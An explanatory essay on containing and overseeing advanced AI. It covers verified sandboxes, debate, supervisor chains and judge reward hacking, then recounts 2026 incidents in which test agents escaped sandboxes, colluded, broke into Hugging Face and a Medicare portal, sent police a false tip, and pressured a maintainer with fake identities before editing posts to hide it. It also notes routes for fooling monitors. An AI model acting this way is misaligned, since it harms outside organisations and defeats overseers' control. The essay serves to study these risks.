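A checker could also avoid passing harmful programs by blocking some harmless ones. The theorem shows only that no checker can avoid both mistakes for every program. A checker that blocked everything would never pass a harmful program. A less drastic one would pass a program only if someone supplied a proof that it stays within set limits. It would block the floodgates program whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nothing useful would be lost. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best anyone can hope for is a small error rate that never reaches zero, but those errors could all consist of blocking harmless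 programs.

The paper's answer is that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, works only for restricted kinds of program, such as train-scheduling software. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would take in the state of the whole world and could not stay within such restrictions. This is the paper's best argument, but it is a judgement about engineering and could change as engineering improves. The paper also claims that a checker would have to simulate the program to predict its effects. That is too strong, because people often prove things about a program without running it. For example, a program with no instruction that can reach a network will send no email, whatever it calculates.

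### Proving that the box holds

The software that confines a model is a better candidate for mathematical proof than the model itself. It can be small, people write it, and the requirement that no data leaves except through one channel is easy to state. A trained model is an enormous table of numbers that no one wrote to be provable, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "harmless". seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Until recently such proofs took years of expert work, so few people attempted them.

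AI has made formal proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 widely used software libraries, in a project with a company called Theorem. Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of more or less random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into proofs. For 239 test programs, it proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. No one could establish this by testing, since the number of possible inputs of that size has more than a hundred million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and Claude failed to find a proof for some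 libraries.

People do not have to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up. This is one of the few cases in which a much less capable judge can reliably assess the work of a more capable author.

But the proofs cover only what somebody stated. The 239 results concern programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs, or that the physical chip behaves like the model. Bugs tend to be in what the proofs leave out, as another project shows. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes how ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in the Lean language. Further testing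 ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the proved code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the underlying software that Lean programs run on. This is a very good result for a compression program, but it is more worrying for a container, because an AI looking for a way out would concentrate on whatever the proofs did not cover.

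The statement being proved can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The AI specified, without saying so, that x must be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from a condition that never holds, so the false claim became provable. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database system kept its copies in agreement, it largely reproduced the textbook version of the method. That description passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to the actual system.

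These mistakes were probably unintentional, but an AI that wanted to get out of a container could make similar ones on purpose. If the same AI writes the container, the definition of "contained" and the proof, the checker guarantees only that the container meets that definition. People would still have to read the definition and decide whether it is what they want.

### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

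Yampolskiy argued in 2012 that an AI should never be let out of its box. He went further in a 2022 paper, which the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt summarises in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. According to Hunt, the paper argues that people cannot understand how AI systems work or predict what they will do, even well short of superintelligence, and so have no hope of controlling them as they improve. Hunt adds that any solution will be "only probabilistic, not airtight" and that a superintelligence will exploit any hole, however small.

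The inference from unpredictable to uncontrollable is doubtful. Nobody can predict which move a strong chess program will choose, but anyone can predict that the move will be legal if the software running the board accepts only legal moves. The agents that edited the board to beat Stockfish could do so because their set-up allowed changes other than legal moves. Unpredictable behaviour inside a container is a problem only if the container has a hole, so the argument depends on whether every container must have one that a superintelligence could find.

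The word "probabilistic" also covers safeguards of very different strengths. A lock with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each day has about a 31% chance of failing within a year, which is too high for confining a superintelligence. A random 128-bit password is also only probabilistically secure, since an attacker might guess it the first time, but trying every possibility at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. An attacker who keeps trying is likely to get past the lock eventually, but in practice will get past the password only by finding a way around it.

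Yampolskiy does not consider control strictly impossible. He told Hunt that research on it might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%, and that this may be better than nothing. Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that what matters is whether a solution is good enough.

### Limits that apply to any attacker

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, set out the opposing case in 2025 in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They think engineers should treat a superintelligence as an extremely capable attacker that still has limits. Some calculations take too long for any computer, nobody can recover information that a message does not contain, and acting on the physical world takes energy, materials and time.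 They want to build safeguards on these limits. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and do not expect a perfect defence, but they think good safeguards would slow an attacker down, force it to use more resources and make it easier to detect.

The limits on calculation are the least secure of the three. The ciphers that protect most communication rely on mathematical problems that seem hard, but a better mathematician might find a shortcut. Even a proof that these problems are hard would leave a gap. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that results in complexity theory are mainly about methods that solve every instance of a problem, and that a particular instance may have some regularity that makes it easy. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues has the same gap, since people can verify some programs even though no method can verify them all. With ciphers the gap helps the attacker, because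 an AI might break a particular cipher even if no method can break every one.

Limits on information are much firmer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine that two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob add defences. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leakage and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, in case AIvan can break any cipher that depends on a problem being hard to solve, they use a one-time pad.

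Suppose Alice's message is 1011. She and Bob have met in private and agreed on a key of four random bits, 0110. Alice compares the message with the key bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ciphertext | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bob combines 1101 with the key in the same way and gets 1011 back. AIvan sees only 1101. For each of the 16 possible messages, exactly one key would have produced that ciphertext. The key would be 1101 if the message was 0000, and 0010 if it was 1111. Alice and Bob picked the key at random, so all 16 keys are equally likely. If the 16 messages were equally likely before AIvan saw the ciphertext, they still are. Trying every key would give AIvan a list of every four-bit message and no way to choose between them. More intelligence doesn't help, because the ciphertext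 contains no information about which of the 16 messages Alice sent.

This works only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If Alice uses 0110 again to send 0011, the second ciphertext is 0101. By comparing it with the first, AIvan can tell that the two messages differ only in their first bit. Soviet officials misused their pads in a similar way during the Second World War. They printed some pages twice, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic even though the mathematics of the pad was sound.

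Even with a perfect pad, AIvan can see that Alice sent a message and when she sent it. If AIvan can change the ciphertext on its way to Bob, flipping its first bit will flip the first bit of what Bob reads, which could turn a "no" into a "yes". An AI that has broken into Alice's computer can also read the message before she encrypts it.

A one-time pad is better suited to keeping secrets from an AI than to confining it. It could protect the password to the container, but it could not show whether the AI's advice is safe to follow, and the AI can't work on encrypted data unless someone decrypts it first. Two AIs that shared a key could use the same method to hide their messages from the people monitoring them.

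*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, argues that the report's safeguards are unlikely to last. The report recommends air gaps, which means keeping computers off any network, but in 2010 experts discovered that a program called Stuxnet had crossed one, probably on a USB stick, to sabotage Iranian centrifuges. The commentary also notes that the repeated security re-evaluations the report calls for could take years, and an AI might improve faster than that. These are good objections to relying on today's air gaps and procedures, but they do not apply to the one-time pad, which fails only when someone gets the key or breaks the rules for using it.

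According to the commentary, the RAND approach of protecting power stations, weapons and other likely targets has one large advantage, which is that it would make them safer from any AI and from people using one. Confinement at a careful laboratory does nothing about an open-weight model that someone else runs unconfined. The disadvantage of the RAND approach is that a great many targets would need protection.

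### People with the keys

Any useful container for an AI has people around it who can open it. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, ran role-playing experiments in which he played a confined AI and tried to persuade a volunteer to let him out, using only typed messages. According to the commentary on the RAND report, he often won. There were only a few games and no real disaster was at stake, so they are weak evidence of how often a trained guard would give way. But they show that an ordinary human with no special knowledge of the guard can sometimes persuade the guard to open the container.

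Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain for the AI too, and that a failed attempt may expose it. They recommend requiring several people to act together. Cryptographers can split a key into five shares so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. As with the one-time pad, greater intelligence does not help someone with too few shares work out the key.

Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each key-holder to release it. If there is only one key-holder, it gets out 10% of the time. If three of five key-holders must agree, and each decides independently, its chance of getting out falls to about 0.9%. The chance of persuading exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five, and the chances of persuading four or all five make up the rest. The AI would also usually meet a refusal before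 it persuaded enough of the others, and the person who refused could raise the alarm.

If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one key-holder, requiring it to persuade at least three out of five cuts its chance of success to about 0.9%, which is better than a tenfold improvement. The benefit depends on the 10% figure. If the AI has a 50% chance with each person, it also has a 50% chance of persuading three out of five. If it has a 70% chance with each, it succeeds against the group 84% of the time, which makes the group less secure than a single guard. Even at 0.9% per attempt, a hundred separate attempts would succeed at least once about 58% of the time, so an alarm that limits the number of attempts is as important as the extra key-holders.

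Independence is the weaker assumption. The same AI would be trying to persuade all five people, so it could use what it learned in the first conversation in the second, and use anyone it had won over to reassure the rest. If the AI finds an argument that convinces everybody one time in ten, and otherwise convinces nobody, each key-holder still gives way 10% of the time. But they all do so together, so the system fails as often as it would with one guard.

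A confined AI could persuade its key-holders with an honest argument. During an epidemic, it might truthfully say that it could design a vaccine sooner with access to a laboratory, and five conscientious key-holders might all agree for the same good reason. Organisers could make the key-holders more independent by drawing them from rival institutions and keeping them from talking to the AI. But the key-holders would then know less about whether it should be let out and would have to rely on someone else to tell them, and the AI could try to persuade that person instead.

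If a superintelligence escaped, humans might have no other way to stop it. According to *Option control*, the strongest argument against relying on confinement is the claim that only another superintelligent agent could stop one from gaining a decisive advantage. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer looked at ways of fighting an AI that had already spread around the world and concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable. Shutting down large parts of the internet would severely disrupt essential services and would probably still miss some copies, because the network has so many alternative routes. A specialised AI released to hunt down the first one could itself get out of control.

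## Whether weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems

Even if an AI stays confined, people still have to decide whether to act on its output. A company that asked a confined AI to design a vaccine would need to know that the design was safe before anyone received the vaccine. No universal checker can exist, so supervisors have to judge each piece of work individually, which is much harder if they could not have done the work themselves.

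Some work is easy to check even for someone who couldn't have produced it. A child can check a finished sudoku, and a small program can check a proof of 17 million lines. But a manager who can't program can see that a new app runs but not whether it leaks its users' passwords. The manager could ask the programmer, which helps only if the programmer is honest.

Developers rely on such judgements when they train models as well as when they use them. Training often rewards answers that a human or AI judge scores highly, so it also rewards any kind of mistake the judge overlooks. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured it in small models learning to solve school maths problems. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% during training, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. Another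 judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Both judges were several times larger than the models they judged, so being larger did not prevent this.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes AI judges looking for solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut. The judges missed such shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves. For example, a model might solve a problem meant to test mathematical analysis by repeatedly halving a range of numbers until it closes in on the answer. Every step is correct, but the model has shown no skill in analysis.

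### Debate

Scalable oversight tries to help a weak supervisor by using strong systems that the supervisor doesn't fully trust. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a weaker judge, either a person or another model. Each debater earns a reward when the judge sides with it, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

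Suppose an AI says that a program of 10,000 lines is safe to install. The judge has no time to read it all. But if the opposing AI points to line 6,212 and says that this line sends the user's password to a stranger, the judge has one line to check. The first AI can reply that the line does something else, and the argument continues until it reaches a point that the judge can settle. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A dishonest debater might instead make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't show the judge where.

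The best recent evidence for debate comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult maths problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the model also played a critic, arguing to the judge that each solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. At its best, the model trained by debate got 74.7% of the problems right, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy did not fall after its peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

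In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words solved this problem but kept the critic from making more complicated points. Kenton and colleagues think that without a limit like this, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge. They tested only mathematics, where every problem had a definite answer.

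Debate helps only some judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, making the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The critic made no difference unless both conditions held. This rule is plausible but needs more testing, because it rests on only five pairings.

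A single criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Using only one criticism makes the method less work to run, but departs from the original idea of an argument that narrows until the judge can settle it. Rebuttals may be more useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, an extra round compensated for the change.

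### People as judges

When the judge is a person, debate has to overcome what that person already believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 507 people each chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones. About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude raised the share who chose correctly from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consulting a single AI that argued for one of the statements did not help.

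This is an improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. The best result, 65.3%, came from combining several people's answers after a debate and giving more weight to the confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate did not help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, had also found that debate beat a single adviser, by 10% overall. Accuracy rose by 15.2% among people with mainstream views but by only 4.7% among sceptics, who had more to correct.

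Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, is a particular problem when the judge knows which answer the AI prefers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants knew that the AI model helping them was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. People answered 55% correctly on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers.

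Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people working alone. They concluded that those people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, but this advantage shrinks as models improve.

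These volunteers were not experts, and the models date from 2023, so trained reviewers with improved methods might do better. But a reviewer at an AI company has good reason to think the company's model is usually right, which makes its errors easy to overlook.

Replacing people with AI judges does not clearly solve the problem. Some of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested started out far more accurate than the people, but debate improved them less reliably. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. None of the small open-weight models improved significantly. When three copies of one model discussed a debate as a panel of judges, a copy that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 18%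 of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

### Chains of supervisors

A person may be unable to supervise a superintelligence directly, but might manage a system only slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust that system, it could supervise a somewhat stronger one, which could supervise a stronger one still. No supervisor in the chain would have to deal with a large capability gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such a chain would work, using results from four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", which tries to get past it:

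- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers discuss who among them is secretly working against the rest, and vote to remove suspects. The villagers are the Guards.
- In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers and the Guard judges who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

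The researchers had language models play these games in different pairings and rated them with the Elo system from chess, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Players with equal ratings are each expected to win half the time, and a player 400 points ahead has a 91% chance of winning. The researchers gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

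They expected skill at a game to follow general ability in three stages. Below some level, a model can't play at all, like a toddler at chess, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, skill rises with general ability in a roughly straight line. Eventually it stops rising, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw however clever they are. A simple counting game showed this pattern. In the four oversight games, the line's slope differed considerably between Guards and Houdinis. The last column of the table below gives the estimated chance that a chain succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

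| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have the highest success rate by far, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin. A random player in the Guard's position would almost never win the other three games, so their lower rates are not directly comparable with Debate's. All four rates are poor for a safeguard. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. The estimated success rates generally fall further for systems more than 400 points ahead.

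### How many steps to take

Why a chain sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't is easier to see with invented numbers. In the following illustration, which uses a simplified version of the formula from Engels and colleagues, skill rises equally fast for both sides. Let *b* be the supervisor's advantage in Elo points over an opponent of the same general ability. It might have such an advantage because hiding a flaw is harder than finding one. The chance of success at each step is

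1 / (1 + 10^((gap − b)/400)),

where the gap is the difference in general ability between the two systems at that step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for its steps. For a total gap of 400 points:

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Each step, b = 400 | Whole chain, b = 400 | Each step, b = 0 | Whole chain, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
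| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

If the supervisor has a 400-point advantage, splitting the gap into two steps raises the overall chance of success from 50% to 58%. With four steps, each step is more likely to succeed, but all four must succeed, and the overall chance falls to 52%. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best when the supervisor has no advantage. However small the step, such a supervisor has at most a 50% chance against a stronger opponent, and every step must succeed, so adding steps lowers the overall chance.

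Chains are more useful across larger gaps. If the total gap is 800 points and the supervisor's advantage is still 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time and four steps succeed 33% of the time, which still means failing two times out of three. Adding supervisors to the chain would not be enough to do much better. Developers would also have to find tasks or rules that favour the supervisor more strongly.

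Developers would also have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of systems. Even a chain with a 99% chance of success, run once a month, would probably fail at least once within six years. How much that matters depends on whether a failure is permanent.

### From games to real supervision

The figures for the four games do not give the chance of keeping control of a real superintelligence. The tested models covered a range of only 274 points in general ability, so the results at 400 points extrapolate beyond the data. The models date from early 2025 or before. Researchers told them to play the villain, which is different from having a villain's aims. A model that role-plays an escape well might also be unable to carry one out. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which is only a rough guide to ability.

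The games may make oversight look harder than it is. A real supervisor can run tests, consult colleagues or delay a decision, and has other safeguards if it misses something. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models were more likely to produce a working flaw, but no better at getting one past the Guard. Some of the simplifications, however, make oversight look easier. The formula multiplies the probabilities of success at each step as if the steps were independent, but a system that had fooled its own supervisor would then supervise the next system and could deliberately let it through. The debate game assumes that the debaters are opponents, but two very capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

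The capability gap may also not be the right thing to measure. Wang found that how thoroughly a model fooled its judge depended on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, and found no clear evidence that the gap between model and judge had a separate effect. A skilled judge might therefore resist a stronger system better than the gap suggests. But the study covered only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model.

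No experiment has tested these methods on a system that is superhuman in most domains, and they may not work on one. A judge can settle a debate only if the argument eventually reaches something the judge understands, and some of a superintelligence's reasons may never do so. With a chain of AI supervisors, no person has to understand those reasons, but each supervisor must be aligned, and nobody yet knows how to verify that. Better oversight methods could even increase the danger if developers used them to justify building systems that people cannot monitor.

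### Limiting actions without judging the work

A weaker supervisor might be able to notice something unusual about a task without understanding it. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let a strong agent propose several actions and score them by its own preferences. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score each action, and the agent is penalized for choosing one that they score very differently from the fallback. If the penalties are large enough, the agent chooses the fallback.

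The penalty adjusts automatically. If people will tolerate violations in 5% of actions, it rises by 95 units after each violation and falls by 5 after each safe action, so it settles only when about 5% of actions are violations. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run violation rate stays at or below the chosen target even if someone picks the situations to provoke violations. In a test on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept the violation rate of a stronger agent with bad aims close to the target.

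The proof requires a safe fallback, and doing nothing is not always safe, as with a surgeon halfway through an operation. It also requires somebody to observe each violation. If a flaw goes unnoticed, the system counts the action as safe and becomes less cautious. The method is therefore promising for frequent, visible and minor harms, but much less suitable for preventing a single disaster, because an average violation rate of 5% still allows one of the violations to be an escape.

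### Supervision in practice

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Companies do have AI systems review the work of other AI systems, but that alone is not debate or a tested chain of supervisors.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human supervisors long before its difficulty does. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. One employee told Anthropic that on some days "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A person in that position may be able to understand each piece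 of code but have no time to read it.

Their remedy is an oral examination. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would discourage people from approving code they had not read, but it would not help with work that nobody could understand, however long they had. For example, the auditors would not expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can.

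*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Better tools could increase how much a company can supervise without closing this gap, because the company might decide that using them takes too much time or money. More capable AI can also widen the gap by creating more work to supervise.

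In May 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, judged in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that existing oversight techniques largely worked well on current systems but depended on conditions that were likely to deteriorate. It also warned that some of this deterioration could go unnoticed, since developers do not routinely track many of the properties involved. By December the institute's testers had found that many of the properties on which monitoring depends were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Developers have already been slow to detect misbehaviour in some real cases, and weaker monitoring would give them less chance to intervene before harm is done.

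## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about detection and disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI learned that agents it was testing had broken into another company's servers. Other organisations then checked their own tests and found more cases, some of them months old. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how quickly people notice an AI system going beyond its limits and how soon they disclose it. Much of the detail comes from the organisations that ran the systems, although OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its agents' behaviour.

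### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

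OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. For each task, the agents had to retrieve a hidden answer. They were supposed to work separately, on machines without open internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and searched for the answers at Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

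OpenAI says it detected the incident on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity on its own network. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and OpenAI reports that the on-call team saw no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. Responders found a serious compromise, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. The people leading the response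 had not realised that agents were cooperating, although other staff had seen them do it.

OpenAI detected this problem three times before the break-in, but each time the control loop failed at the next step, deciding what to do. A better monitor would not have fixed that, because the staff who received the alerts either did not have all the information or did not think it justified stopping a test.

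OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

OpenAI quarantined the research model and temporarily stopped part of the training of its newest models. It also extended the monitoring to all training and tests in which strong models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

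### The Australian Medicare portal

While reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that another agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got in and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

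Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

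According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had waited so that it could give the agencies a full report, and admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The wish to be thorough is understandable, but for at least four weeks OpenAI had a record of a weakness in a government portal that the government did not know about, and anyone else could have found it in that time. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its argument for AI safety legislation.

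### Anthropic's intrusions and the false police tip

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had asked the models to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and had told them that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests. In one case a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

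Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August it found a fourth intrusion, from January, in records its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In October Anthropic published a second group of cases, which it considered much less severe. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had run commands on a server it should not have controlled, submitted sensitive forms, reached data meant for people with a token or a paid account, and got around limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

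In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and sent in a tip, claiming to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from filling in forms.

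Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, a delay they called "unacceptable". The police then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so nobody seems to have wasted any time on it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It is also changing its training, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The disclosure led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

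### The AI Security Institute's own incident

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tests other organisations' models for dangerous abilities. In July it had seven of them try to break into a simulated network in a total of 122 runs. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

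In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

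A security alert on 28 July flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alert came from general network monitoring. AISI notified GitHub, the site where the agent had acted, before publishing its report in August. AISI also paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

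### How long it took

| Incident | Began | Operator noticed | Time to notice | Further time before telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Told GitHub before its August report |
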